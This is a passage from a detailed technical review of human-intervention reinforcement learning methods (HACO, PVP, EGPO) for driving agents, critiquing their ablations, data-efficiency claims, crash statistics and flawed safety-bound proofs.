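HACO is a reason for caution here, because its target also uses the agent's own next action and it still produced an agent that drove toward the edge of the road. Li and colleagues attribute that failure to the proxy values describing the mixed policy, but their TD target does not match that description. It seems more likely that the agent failed because the values keep growing wherever the human drives.

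The experiments suggest that provoked takeovers are not a serious problem for PVP. The main MetaDrive agents reached their destination in 86% of test episodes with no human present, which an agent that relied on being rescued could not do. In recorded training drives, the human also stepped in less as training went on. Still, nobody has compared PVP trained with and without a takeover cost. The DQN version, where provoked takeovers are a greater concern in theory, has only been tested in MiniGrid, where the agent has much less opportunity to provoke a rescue.

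### Weak points of the labels

Fixed labels handle late reactions worse than HACO's comparison does. If the agent is already correcting its mistake when the human steps in, the critic has to fit +1 and −1 to two nearly identical actions. In HACO, the two terms of the comparison cancel, so the TD target alone sets the value. PVP's squared terms do not cancel. If both actions have the same value $Q$ and the TD target is $y$, the critic minimizes $2Q^2+(Q-y)^2$, which gives $Q=y/3$. A good correction with a TD target of 0.9 would get a value of 0.3. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that PVP does not explicitly account for human delay.

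Inconsistent supervision causes a similar conflict. If a person goes left around an obstacle on one occasion and right on the next, each direction may get a label of +1 once and −1 once, so both average 0. This was a problem in MiniGrid, where many situations look identical to the agent because it sees only a seven-by-seven patch of the grid and has no memory. The notes in metadriverse's *pvp*, the published code for the method, recommend always behaving the same way. The person who trained the MiniGrid agents went around each room counterclockwise until reaching the door.

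The labels also cover only two actions in each takeover state. Suppose the human steers at 0.6, which is labelled +1, and the agent proposed 0, which is labelled −1. A critic that fitted a straight line through these two points would give full steering, at 1.0, a value of about 2.3, and the actor would learn to choose it over the human's action. Other takeovers may correct the error, and real networks need not extrapolate linearly, but the limit of 1 strictly applies only to labelled actions.

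Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, make a related criticism. They note that PVP does nothing to keep the policy itself close to human behavior. Their version keeps the labels, the TD loss and the two buffers, but adds behavior cloning to the policy's loss:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[I(s)\log\pi_n(a_h|s)\big]$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 during takeovers and 0 otherwise. The second term directly rewards the policy for making the human's action likely, so overestimated values elsewhere have less influence.

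The cloning term makes the size of the labels matter, because larger labels give the proxy values more weight relative to imitation. In the original PVP, using +10 and −10 would multiply all the values by ten and leave the ranking of actions unchanged. The 2025 version keeps the labels at +1 and −1.

### Removing or changing one part at a time

Peng and colleagues tested the parts of PVP by training more agents with human supervisors. "Human steps" in the table are the steps when the human was in control.

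| Simulator | Version | Success rate | Human steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | Complete PVP | 0.857 ± 0.04 | 14,600 |
| MetaDrive | Environment reward added | 0.755 | 12,800 |
| MetaDrive | No TD loss | 0.220 | 13,500 |
| CARLA | Complete PVP | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 6,600 |
| CARLA | Environment reward added | 0.467 | 4,400 |
| CARLA | No balanced sampling | 0.33 | 2,800 |
| CARLA | No data from the agent's free driving | 0.33 | 4,200 |
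| CARLA | Plain CQL term | 0.27 | 8,000 |
| CARLA | Random policy (based on SAC) | 0.20 | 12,300 |

Only the complete method's result has a standard deviation, so the other versions were probably trained once each. Each figure also comes from the best checkpoint, the saved copy of the agent that scored highest in testing. Choosing checkpoints this way tends to inflate all the figures.

The CARLA tests also look small. The success rates for the altered versions are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each agent may have driven only 15 test episodes. If so, 0.27 and 0.33 differ by a single episode, and the order of the lower four versions means little. The gap between those four and the complete method is more convincing.

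Removing the TD loss had the clearest effect. The agent still learned from every human action and every overridden action, and had nearly as many human steps as with the complete method, but it succeeded in only 22% of episodes. Its average return was 252 instead of 354. Return mostly measures distance, so the agent typically drove a good part of the route before failing. With labels alone, the agent apparently learns to drive reasonably well most of the time, but not reliably enough to finish most routes.

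The agent's own driving data also mattered, even though it has no labels. Without it, the TD loss can spread values only within takeovers, and the critic never learns how ordinary driving leads to the states where the human stepped in. Removing balanced sampling had a similarly large effect, and Peng and colleagues report that training was unstable without it. However, both ablation runs had fewer human steps than the complete method, and the one without balanced sampling had less than half as many, which may account for some of its poor result.

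That explanation does not work for the plain CQL term, which did worse with more human steps. This run is also relevant to provoked takeovers, because it apparently combined HACO's unlimited comparison with no takeover cost. The agent completed 62% of the average route and sometimes arrived, whereas HACO's agent without the cost never arrived. The two experiments used different simulators, and the CQL run kept PVP's deterministic policy and balanced buffers. Still, the result suggests that unlimited values do not always lead to complete failure without a takeover cost.

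The random policy did worst and was the hardest to supervise. Its supervisors reported that the car swayed constantly and that it was hard to react when it suddenly swerved towards the side of the road. But changing from TD3 to SAC also affects the values, because SAC's bonus for randomness enters the TD target as a reward would. If the bonus averages 0.1 per step, it adds up to about 10 over a long drive, which would be much larger than the labels of +1 and −1. Making the policy deterministic is not enough by itself, either. When Peng and colleagues removed the randomness from HACO, its success rate in CARLA fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

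Adding the environment's reward did not help in either simulator, and success rates were lower with it. Peng and colleagues report no significant improvement and suggest that the reward may not match what people want. The cause could also be a mismatch in scale between the reward and the labels. At 29 km/h, a reward of one point per metre gives steady driving a value of about 80. A label of +1 is far below that, so it would pull the value of the human's action below the values of unlabelled actions in the same state. Peng and colleagues do not mention rescaling either, so the result does not show that a reward is useless alongside takeovers.

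## How much data and human time the methods need

Li and colleagues trained each HACO agent in about 50 minutes, and the agents then reached their destinations about as often as SAC agents that had driven a million steps with a reward. Peng and colleagues report a similar result for PVP. In the table, the minutes for PVP in MetaDrive and CARLA are calculated at ten steps per second, and the other times are as reported.

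| Task | Method | Total steps | Human-controlled steps | Minutes with a human | Success rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, new roads | HACO | 30,000 | 8,316 | about 50 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 3 |
| MetaDrive, new roads | PVP (keyboard) | 40,000 | 14,600 | about 67 | 0.857 ± 0.04 | several, number not given |
| MetaDrive, new roads | SAC with reward | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 ± 0.18 | 5 |
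| MetaDrive, new roads | TD3 with reward | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 ± 0.09 | 5 |
| MetaDrive, new roads | PPO with reward | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 ± 0.08 | 5 |
| CARLA, new town | HACO | 8,000 | not given | about 10 | 0.35 | not given |
| CARLA, new town | PPO with reward | 500,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | not given |
| CARLA, training town | PVP | 24,000 | 6,600 | about 40 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | several, number not given |
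| CARLA, training town | TD3 or PPO with reward | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 5 |
| GTA V | PVP | 20,000 | 1,200 | 16 | not given | not given |

In MetaDrive, HACO used one thirty-third of SAC's steps and PVP one twenty-fifth. These ratios may slightly overstate the savings from the human-supervised methods, because they count the full million steps of the SAC runs, and SAC may have reached 0.82 earlier.

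A million steps is about 28 hours of simulated driving, which a computer can do with nobody present. HACO and PVP need less driving than SAC but more human time, not counting the work of writing SAC's reward. Reducing the amount of driving would matter much more on a real car, where driving is slow and a crash is expensive, than in a simulator.

The SAC result also comes from a single set of five runs. The SAC and PPO rows in the PVP paper match those in the HACO paper to the last digit, including the spreads, so Peng and colleagues evidently reused them. They added TD3, the natural comparison because PVP is built on it. In a separate experiment with a gamepad, PVP reached a return of 350 after 37,000 steps, which TD3 had not matched after 300,000. Their conference poster describes the advantage as "10x Faster than RL Baseline", which is about right for these experiments.

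### CARLA, GTA V and MiniGrid

In CARLA's unseen town, HACO and PPO both reached a success rate of 0.35, but HACO took 8,000 steps and PPO took 500,000. Both agents failed on nearly two out of three trips, so the result is evidence of faster learning but little evidence of competence. It also shows that HACO can learn from images, since its image-processing network started untrained.

PVP's CARLA agents did better, but they drove in the town where they had trained. Their data efficiency is also hard to judge against PPO, the reward-based baseline, because PPO's results varied so much between setups. PPO succeeded in 35% of trips in a new town in the HACO study, but in none in its own training town in the PVP study, despite training for twice as many steps. One difference is that the HACO study followed CARLA's original reward, based on speed and progress along the route, while the PVP study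 used one modeled on MetaDrive's.

The comparison with other takeover methods is closer. Peng and colleagues gave each method 24,000 steps in CARLA, and human control varied only from 4,800 to 6,800 steps. PVP succeeded in 73% of test episodes, intervention weighted regression (IWR) in 60%, HG-DAgger in 47% and HACO in 40%. If each test had 15 episodes, as the reported rates suggest, PVP succeeded in about two more episodes than IWR. Its lead over IWR in the share of the route completed, 0.92 to 0.69, is more convincing.

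Peng and colleagues adapted the commercial video game GTA V for training. The simulation runs at 30 steps per second, so the 1,200 human-controlled steps amount to 40 seconds of driving. TD3 needed 300,000 steps for similar performance. However, the agents trained in two scenes and were tested in one other. Peng and colleagues plot the share of the route completed but don't give a success rate.

In MiniGrid, PVP learned to cross two rooms and open the door between them, while ordinary DQN failed. PVP also learned faster than DQN in an easier and a harder layout. Peng and colleagues published these results only as curves. Their poster advertises policy learning in 10 minutes, but the shortest driving experiment timed in the paper took 16 minutes.

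### What counts as human effort

The number of human-controlled steps understates the supervisor's work because they have to watch every step. In HACO's 50 minutes, the person drove for about 14 minutes and watched the road with their hands on the wheel for the other 36. PVP's supervisor drove for about 24 minutes out of 67. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an attentive person throughout training.

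Later papers count human involvement differently. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) counts every PVP step as involving the expert, whether or not the expert takes over. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan) also lists PVP's human involvement as 100%. In that paper's method, AGSA, a separate program decides when to call the human for help, so its comparison with PVP depends heavily on which steps are counted. Counting all steps seems fairer if the supervisor can do nothing else while watching, but the number of human-controlled steps is still a useful measure of how much the agent had to be shown.

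PVP used more human effort than HACO did in its original study. HACO's supervisors controlled 43% fewer steps and finished about 17 minutes sooner, with nearly the same success rate. Peng and colleagues say that PVP needs the least human effort, which is true when it is compared with the MetaDrive baselines in their own study.

Neither count includes preparation. Before the main experiments, each participant in the PVP study had to become familiar with every control device and environment and complete at least ten successful episodes. Sessions lasted no more than an hour, and participants rested at least three hours after each one. These breaks limit how many agents one person can train in a day, even though training each agent takes only an hour.

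Some methods are also more tiring for the human than others. Peng and colleagues asked their five participants to rate how relaxed they felt while training each agent, with 5 as the best score. PVP received 4.7, IWR 4.5, HG-DAgger 3.2 and HACO 2.3. IWR scored higher than HACO even though humans controlled 79% of all steps with IWR and 48% with HACO.

However, the IWR figure probably includes driving recorded before the agent took part. In the HACO study, both IWR and HG-DAgger had to start from a policy cloned from 30,000 recorded human steps, because 10,000 or 20,000 were not enough to teach basic driving. Four rounds of 5,000 steps of shared driving followed. If the totals in the PVP study also include 30,000 recorded steps, the person controlled about 37% of the shared driving with PVP, 39% with IWR, 43% with HG-DAgger and 48% with HACO. This is the same order as in the ratings. A person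 who has to correct an erratic agent more often will plausibly find it more tiring, though four methods are too few to establish a pattern.

In the HACO study, IWR reached a success rate of 0.64 after 50 minutes of recorded driving and about 33 minutes of shared driving. HACO reached 0.83 in 50 minutes without any recordings. HG-DAgger reached only 0.04 with the same data budget as IWR. Li and colleagues attribute IWR's advantage over HG-DAgger to the extra weight IWR gives to takeovers.

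### Single runs and best checkpoints

Li and colleagues trained one agent each with IWR and HG-DAgger, and three with HACO. Peng and colleagues repeated the human-supervised methods fewer than five times and reported no spread for HG-DAgger, IWR and HACO, so these were probably single runs. The lack of repeated runs matters less for HG-DAgger, which scored 0.04 in both studies, than for IWR, which scored 0.64 in one and 0.465 in the other.

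Peng and colleagues also report each experiment's best checkpoint. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 0.80 and each drives 50 test episodes. By chance, the best will score around 0.88 on average. The size of this upward bias depends on the number of checkpoints and episodes, so we can't simply subtract the example's bias from PVP's 0.857. The bias also applies to the baselines that Peng and colleagues ran, but perhaps not to the SAC and PPO results they reused. Li and colleagues do not specify which checkpoint their scores come from. A three-point difference between HACO and PVP is therefore too small to rank them.

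### Why did HACO score 0.83 in one study and 0.355 in the other?

The PVP study reports much worse results for HACO than the original study did. In its main MetaDrive comparison, where supervisors used a keyboard, HACO reached a success rate of 0.139. With a steering wheel, as in the original study, it reached 0.355. The three people who wrote the HACO paper are among the five who wrote the PVP paper, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the lower rates.

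| | Original HACO study | HACO in the PVP study |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with a wheel | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.355 |
| Runs | 3 | apparently 1 |
| Total steps | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of steps under human control | 28% | 53% |
| Software library | RLLib | Stable-Baselines3, apparently |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Weight of the comparison loss | 10 | 1 |
| Driving steps per training round | 100 | 1 |

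The control device cannot explain the drop from 0.83 to 0.355, because both supervisors used a wheel. The rerun had more training, and choosing its best checkpoint should have raised its score. Chance alone is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap is more than ten times the spread between the original runs.

The smaller batch is a plausible cause, because HACO samples uniformly from a single buffer. If 30 of 20,000 recorded steps show the car accelerating from a standstill, about four in five batches of 1,024 will contain at least one of those steps, compared with about one in six batches of 128. The smaller batches may therefore have worsened the forgetting that Peng and colleagues criticize in HACO.

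The total amount of training may also differ. The rerun made one update per driving step and processed about 5 million sampled steps. At the same rate, the original would have processed about 31 million, but Li and colleagues do not list how many updates they made per round. The higher learning rate makes each update larger, which could offset some of the difference but also makes training noisier.

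In HACO, human driving affects the critic roughly like a reward of half the loss weight per step, which is 5 in the original and 0.5 in the rerun. The takeover cost was not reduced to match, so a takeover with a cost of 1 cancels the value of about a fifth of a step of human driving in the original and about two steps in the rerun. The lower weight could therefore make the agent too cautious, but it should also limit the growth in proxy values that Peng and colleagues say makes HACO's steering unstable. Without a run that changes only the weight, it is hard to say whether the lower weight helped or hurt.

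Changing the software library can also change details that neither paper lists. Such changes might explain almost any difference in performance, so the explanation is weak until someone identifies the detail responsible.

The supervisor could matter as much as the settings. When Li and colleagues had a person take over less often but for longer stretches, HACO's success rate fell to 0.397, close to the 0.355 in the rerun. The person in the rerun was in control nearly twice as much as the original supervisors. A habit of long takeovers could explain this, but a badly trained agent would also need more human driving, so the takeover rate can't show whether the extra human driving caused the poor training or resulted from it.

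Peng and colleagues describe HACO's result with the wheel as good performance and do not explain why it is so far below HACO's original result. One test would be to run the original code and settings with the new supervisors. Until then, PVP's large lead over HACO in their study is weak evidence that PVP's labels are better than HACO's losses. With a wheel, PVP reached 0.81 after 40,000 steps, 10,300 of them controlled by the human. HACO's original result was about as good with less data.

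### HACO and PVP in later papers

Later papers have used HACO and PVP as baselines. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) ran both with human supervisors in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*. The robot-gated study from the same group ran PVP with a trained driving program as the supervisor, and the AGSA study ran it with inexperienced people.

| Study | Supervisor | Total steps | Baseline and success rate |
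|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive preference learning, MetaDrive | Real people | 10,000 | PVP 0.46 ± 0.08; HACO 0.11 ± 0.05 |
| Robot-gated learning, MetaDrive | Program | 2,000 | PVP 0.62 ± 0.06 |
| Robot-gated learning, MiniGrid Four Room | Program | 2,000 | PVP 0.34 ± 0.10 |
| AGSA, MetaDrive | Inexperienced people, with control delays | 20,000 | PVP 0.17 ± 0.01 |

None of these runs lasted as long as the original experiments. In the preference-learning study, PVP agents trained for a quarter as long as in the original experiment, and HACO agents for a third as long. PVP's 0.46 is compatible with 0.857 after 40,000 steps, since an agent can improve a lot in the remaining 30,000. HACO's 0.11 is consistent with the low scores in the PVP study, but it doesn't show how HACO would have scored after 30,000 steps. Cai and colleagues trained five agents with each method, so the gap they found between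 PVP and HACO at this early stage is more reliable than the earlier single-run comparison.

PVP appears to learn much faster in the robot-gated study, where a program supervises the agent instead of a person. It reached 0.62 after 2,000 steps, about 400 of them controlled by the program. With real people, it had reached only 0.46 after 10,000 steps, 4,900 of them controlled by the people. The program takes over whenever the agent's action differs from its own by more than a set amount. Unlike a person, it reacts immediately and applies the same rule every time.

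Behavior cloning indicates more directly how much easier it is to learn from a program than from a person. In the robot-gated study, a clone trained on 2,000 steps of the program's driving succeeded in 33% of episodes. In the preference-learning study, a clone trained on 20,000 steps of human driving never succeeded. Both studies used MetaDrive and came from the same group. The difference is similar for HG-DAgger, which reached a success rate of 0.61 after 2,000 steps supervised by the program, but only 0.04 after 50,000 steps with a human in the HACO study. Results with simulated supervisors therefore give little indication of how many minutes a real person would need.

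Another problem with PVP's 0.62 is that it may not measure PVP's value learning. Cai and colleagues write that they trained the policy in all the interactive baselines by imitating the expert's actions, to compare only the rules for taking over. These baselines may include PVP. Its result in MetaDrive is almost the same as HG-DAgger's, as one might expect if both policies learned by imitation, but in MiniGrid PVP scored 0.34 and HG-DAgger 0.20. The scores also come from the best checkpoints of five runs.

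The AGSA study was carried out mainly at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, outside the group that developed PVP. It is only partly independent, because its first author also led the work on TS2C together with three of PVP's developers. PVP's score of 0.17 after 20,000 steps is much lower than the 0.46 in the preference-learning study after half as many. But Xue and colleagues deliberately made supervision harder. They recruited students with little or no experience of MetaDrive, added random delays to the controls and sometimes sped up the simulation. The low score is therefore evidence about PVP under poor supervision, and does not contradict the original result. (The spread of ±0.01 over three runs is surprisingly small for novices working under random delays.)

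The AGSA paper's results for behavior cloning and GAIL, another imitation method, match those in the PVP paper, including the returns and their spreads, so they are not new evidence. The HAIM-DRL study is not a reliable independent check on HACO either, because its ablation figures are suspiciously similar to HACO's.

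## What the safety counts and bounds show

Li and colleagues counted about 30 crash events while HACO learned to drive, compared with about 2,760 for SAC. HACO trained with an attentive person ready to take over, so the difference is weak evidence about how safely the agent drives without one. The published numbers for driving without a person are much less favorable to takeover methods.

### Crash events during training

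The totals below come from MetaDrive. The papers do not report rates, so the last column gives each total divided by the number of steps.

| Driver during training | Study | Crash events | Steps | Per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO with a human | HACO | 30 ± 11 | 30,000 | 1.0 |
| PVP with a human (keyboard) | PVP | 77 ± 9 | 40,000 | 1.9 |
| HACO with a human (keyboard) | PVP | 130 | 40,000 | 3.3 |
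| Human alone | PVP | 39 | 30,000 | 1.3 |
| TD3 | PVP | 1,740 ± 620 | 1,000,000 | 1.7 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | both | 1,840 ± 490 | 1,000,000 | 1.8 |
| SAC | both | 2,760 ± 950 | 1,000,000 | 2.8 |
| PPO | both | 24,340 ± 3,560 | 1,000,000 | 24.3 |

SAC had 92 times as many crash events as HACO, but it drove for 33 times as many steps, so its crash rate per step was only 2.8 times as high. PVP had fewer crash events than TD3 only because it trained for fewer steps. TD3 had 23 times as many crash events in 25 times as many steps, so its rate was slightly lower than PVP's.

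The total number of crashes during training is the right measure if the aim is to end up with one competent agent, because on a real car every crash would add to the repair bill. A method that needs 40,000 steps has less time to crash than one that needs a million.

The crash rate matters more to someone sitting in the car for an hour. At the rates above, an hour of driving (36,000 steps) would include about 69 crash events with PVP and 63 with TD3. The rate also better indicates what would happen if a harder task required much longer training.

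The comparison of rates has a weakness, because SAC's and TD3's figures are averages over a million steps. An untrained agent probably crashes more often than a half-trained one, and if so, supervision helps most in the first hour. A fair test would compare the first 40,000 steps of each method, but the published totals do not separate these out. Each time step of contact also counts as one event, so a supervisor who quickly steers away after hitting a barrier lowers the count without preventing the collision.

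Some of the crash events happen while the human is driving. If the human in the PVP study crashed as often during takeovers as when driving alone, the 14,600 human-controlled steps would account for about 19 of the 77 events. The true share could be higher, since takeovers tend to begin in awkward situations.

PVP was not the safest of the human-supervised methods during training. In the same study, Peng and colleagues counted 56 crash events for HG-DAgger and 52 for IWR, apparently in one run each. Human supervision still clearly helped compared with GAIL, which imitates recorded driving but learns without a human ready to take over. GAIL had 25,900 crash events in two million training steps, or about 13 per 1,000 steps, and never reached its destination in testing.

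The count also depends on the supervisor's controls. PVP had 77 crash events with a keyboard, 21 with a gamepad and 12 with a steering wheel, all in 40,000 steps. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) later reran PVP and reported about 34 in 50,000 steps, or 0.7 per 1,000. A single rate for PVP therefore means little without the conditions of the experiment.

(HACO's published total is 30.14, averaged over three runs. Three whole-number counts would give an average ending in .00, .33 or .67, so the figure probably comes from logged averages instead of a direct count.)

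### Crash events when the agent drives alone

Test safety cost is an average per episode, while the training figures are per step. The human in the PVP study had 39 crash events in total and 0.39 per episode, so they must have driven about 100 episodes of 300 steps each. The fourth column below uses this episode length for a rough conversion, assuming that the agents' episodes were equally long.

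| Driver | Success rate | Crash events per test episode | Per 1,000 steps alone (rough) | Per 1,000 steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.97 | 0.39 | 1.3 | – |
| TD3 | 0.70 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| SAC | 0.82 | 0.73 ± 1.18 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| HACO (original study) | 0.83 | 0.79 ± 0.31 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| PVP, keyboard | 0.86 | 0.90 ± 0.15 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| PVP, gamepad | 0.92 | 1.31 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
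| PVP, wheel | 0.81 | 1.54 | 5.1 | 0.3 |

PVP's agents crashed more than twice as often as the human and almost twice as often as TD3's agents. The gap between PVP and TD3 is large compared with the spread between runs. Part of it arises because TD3's agents reached their destinations less often, and a car that leaves the road early has less time to hit anything. But this explains only part of the gap. Average return, which mostly measures distance, was 318 for TD3 and 354 for PVP, and PVP still had about 1.7 times as many crash events per point of return.

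SAC's results vary too much between runs to show whether HACO or PVP is safer than SAC. HACO looks less safe than the human in its study, who averaged 0.16 crash events per episode.

TD3's safety cost was probably lower partly because its reward penalized crashes. PVP's agents learned about crashes only from takeovers, and an agent never experiences a collision if its supervisor always steps in just before one. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to use the finished agent.

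The last two columns show how much the supervisor's presence contributes to safety. TD3 and SAC crashed about as often in testing as in training, since nobody protected them in either. HACO and PVP crashed more often once the human left. The increase was largest for PVP with a wheel, which had the fewest crash events in training and the most per episode in testing. With better controls, the human may have rescued the car earlier, so the agent got less practice near obstacles. But the wheel and gamepad results apparently come from one run each, so the reversal could be chance.

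Success rate is a poor measure of safety because a collision in MetaDrive does not end the episode. The agent in the gamepad run reached the destination in 92% of episodes but still averaged 1.31 crash events.

In the *From Learning to Mastery* rerun, PVP did somewhat better, with 0.65 crash events per episode and a success rate of 0.80. That paper also lists 0.39 crash events and a success rate of 0.97 for its human driver. Both figures match those in the PVP paper, and the human returns in the two papers, 377.523 and 347.523, differ by a single digit, so the human results may not have been measured independently.

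HACO compares better with reinforcement learning in CARLA, where Li and colleagues report a test safety cost of 11.84 for HACO and 80.84 for PPO, both with a success rate of 0.35. But nearly 12 crash events per episode is still far from safe driving. In the small trial of EGPO with a human supervisor, the EGPO agent crashed more often in testing than SAC-Lagrangian, averaging 0.12 crash events per episode compared with 0.06, although SAC-Lagrangian had crashed far more during training.

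### A bound on danger during training

The EGPO, HACO and PVP papers each prove an upper bound on the discounted count of dangerous actions during training, where a dangerous action at step $t$ adds $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the count reaches its maximum of 100 if every action is dangerous. A steady rate of one dangerous action per 1,000 steps gives a count of 0.1.

The bounds depend on how often the supervisor makes two kinds of error. The probability that the supervisor's own action is dangerous is at most $\epsilon$. The probability that the agent's action is dangerous and the supervisor lets it through is at most $\kappa$.

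PVP has the simplest bound. Peng and colleagues count actions that violate the human's intention, which can include breaking a traffic rule as well as crashing. If $S$ is their discounted number and $\psi$ is the takeover rate, then

$$S\ \le\ \frac{\kappa+\epsilon\,\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

At each step, either the agent or the human acts. The probability that the agent acts and its action is bad is at most $\kappa$. The human acts on a share $\psi$ of steps and makes a mistake with probability at most $\epsilon$, which adds at most $\epsilon\psi$. Each step therefore contributes at most $\kappa+\epsilon\psi$ before discounting. The discount factors $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the discounted total is at most $(\kappa+\epsilon\psi)/(1-\gamma)$.

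The term $\epsilon\psi$ needs a stronger assumption than the one in the paper, which limits the human's error rate only on average over all states. People probably make more mistakes during takeovers, because that is when driving is difficult. Suppose the human would err on 0.1% of steps overall, but all of these errors fall within the 37% of steps when the human is in control. Human errors then contribute 0.001 per step instead of 0.00037. Dropping $\psi$ from the formula repairs the proof and gives the slightly weaker bound $(\kappa+\epsilon)/(1-\gamma)$.

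### The bounds for HACO and EGPO

The bound that Li and colleagues print for HACO is

$$V\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\epsilon+\kappa+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon^2}{1-\gamma}K'\right]$$

where $V$ is the discounted number of actions that lead directly to an unsafe state. The tolerance $K'$ measures how much freedom the human gives the agent. In each state, the human accepts a certain set of actions, and $K'$ is the area of the largest such set. With steering and throttle both running from −1 to 1, all possible actions together have an area of 4.

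For EGPO, Peng and colleagues prove

$$V\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left[1+\frac1\eta+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K'_\eta\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the threshold of the probability switch and $K'_\eta$ is the area of the largest set of actions the switch accepts. The bound has no $\kappa$ because the switch accepts an action only if the expert's probability density for it is at least $\eta$. If the expert chooses unsafe actions with total probability at most $\epsilon$, the unsafe actions that pass the switch cover an area of at most $\epsilon/\eta$. Raising $\eta$ shrinks both this area and $K'_\eta$, so a stricter switch makes the bound smaller.

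Both proofs compare the mixed policy with the supervisor driving alone. Let $V_h(s)$ be the human's discounted number of failures from state $s$ onward, which is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Takeover steps add nothing to the comparison, since the human is driving in both cases. What remains is the difference the agent makes in a single step:

$$\int_{\mathcal{A}_h(s)}\pi_n(a|s)\,\big[C(s,a)+\gamma V_h(s')-V_h(s)\big]\,da$$

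Here, $\mathcal{A}_h(s)$ is the set of actions the human accepts, and $C(s,a)$ is 1 if the action leads to an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The proof bounds the first two terms separately and drops the third because it can only lower the total.

### The missing density

For the first term, Li and colleagues write

$$\int_{\mathcal{A}_h(s)}\pi_n(a|s)\,C(s,a)\,da\ \le\ \int_{\mathcal{A}_h(s)}C(s,a)\,da\ \le\ \kappa$$

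The first inequality drops the policy $\pi_n(a|s)$. Because $\pi_n$ is a density here, the step can fail wherever it exceeds 1.

Suppose steering is the only control and the human overlooks an unsafe range of steering values 0.001 wide. The right-hand integral is then 0.001. If the agent's steering follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, centered on that range, its density there is about 4. The agent therefore chooses an unsafe action with probability of about 0.004, four times the supposed maximum.

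The inequality holds for an agent that picks actions uniformly, because its density is only 1/4 with two controls. It becomes unreliable as the agent's policy concentrates on fewer actions. Li and colleagues list a target entropy of 2.0 for HACO's policy, but the highest possible entropy for two controls between −1 and 1 is about 1.39. They probably mean −2, which is SAC's usual setting for two controls. A normal distribution with that entropy has a standard deviation of about 0.09 in each control and a peak density of about 20, so the error could be large in an ordinary training run. A deterministic agent could choose the same overlooked unsafe action every time, even though $\kappa$ would be zero because a single action has no area.

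The second term has the same problem, because the proof again drops the density and replaces it with the area $K'$. The second-to-last line contains $\gamma\epsilon K'/(1-\gamma)$, but the final bound mistakenly has $\epsilon^2$ in place of $\epsilon$. With an error rate of 0.001, this makes the term 1,000 times too small.

HACO's bound is easy to repair. If $\kappa$ is the probability that the agent chooses an unsafe action and the human accepts it, a step-by-step count like the one in the PVP proof gives a bound of $(\epsilon+\kappa)/(1-\gamma)$. This is lower than the bound Li and colleagues print, so their formula is correct under this definition of $\kappa$, although their proof does not establish it.

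EGPO's proof drops the density in the same two places and is harder to repair because it has no $\kappa$ to redefine. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\eta=0.05$, unsafe actions that pass the switch can cover an area of 0.02. An agent with a density of 20 throughout that area would choose one of them 40% of the time. The switch would allow this even if the expert hardly ever chose these actions, because it only checks that the expert's density is above the threshold.

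Huang and colleagues later derived a bound of the same kind as HACO's for HAIM-DRL. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) repeats HACO's formula, including the $\epsilon^2$, for a version of PVP that learns a distribution of proxy values. But it describes $K'$ as the size of the set in which the expert can intervene, whereas HACO's $K'$ measures the actions the expert does not override.

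### What the bounds come to

All values below use $\epsilon=\kappa=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$. The takeover rate is 0.37, as in PVP's keyboard runs. The other settings are illustrative, with $K'=K'_\eta=1$ and $\eta=0.05$. The last column converts each bound into a steady number of dangerous actions per 1,000 steps.

| Formula | Discounted count | Per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor driving alone | 0.10 | 1 |
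| PVP | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| PVP without $\psi$, or HACO repaired | 0.20 | 2 |
| HACO as printed | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| HACO with $\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon^2$ | 10.1 | 101 |
| EGPO | 12.0 | 120 |

HACO's corrected bound and EGPO's bound allow a dangerous action about once a second, even when the supervisor makes each kind of error only once in 1,000 steps. Both bounds are high because the proofs discard the term $-V_h(s)$ and then, at every step, add the human's failures over the entire rest of the drive without subtracting those already counted. If $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ rise to 0.01, the bounds become 101 and 120, which are uninformative because the count cannot exceed 100.

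The bounds for PVP and the repaired version of HACO are tight enough to be informative if the error rates are realistic. An $\epsilon$ of about 0.001 is realistic, because the human in the PVP study had 1.3 crash events per 1,000 steps. Nobody measured $\kappa$. If each crash event counts as one violation, PVP's training rate of 1.9 crash events per 1,000 steps implies that $\kappa$ is at least about 0.0014.

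The real value of $\kappa$ is probably higher, since many dangerous actions do not end in a crash and people react late. If a supervisor takes over every 20 seconds, each time half a second after the agent's driving becomes dangerous, the agent performs five dangerous actions in every 200 steps. Then $\kappa$ is 0.025 and PVP's bound rises from 0.14 to 2.5. A tired or distracted supervisor would miss more.

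$\kappa$ depends on the agent as well as the supervisor. If 5% of the agent's actions are dangerous and the supervisor misses one in 50 of these, $\kappa$ is 0.001. An agent that takes dangerous actions twice as often doubles $\kappa$, even if the supervisor is just as attentive.

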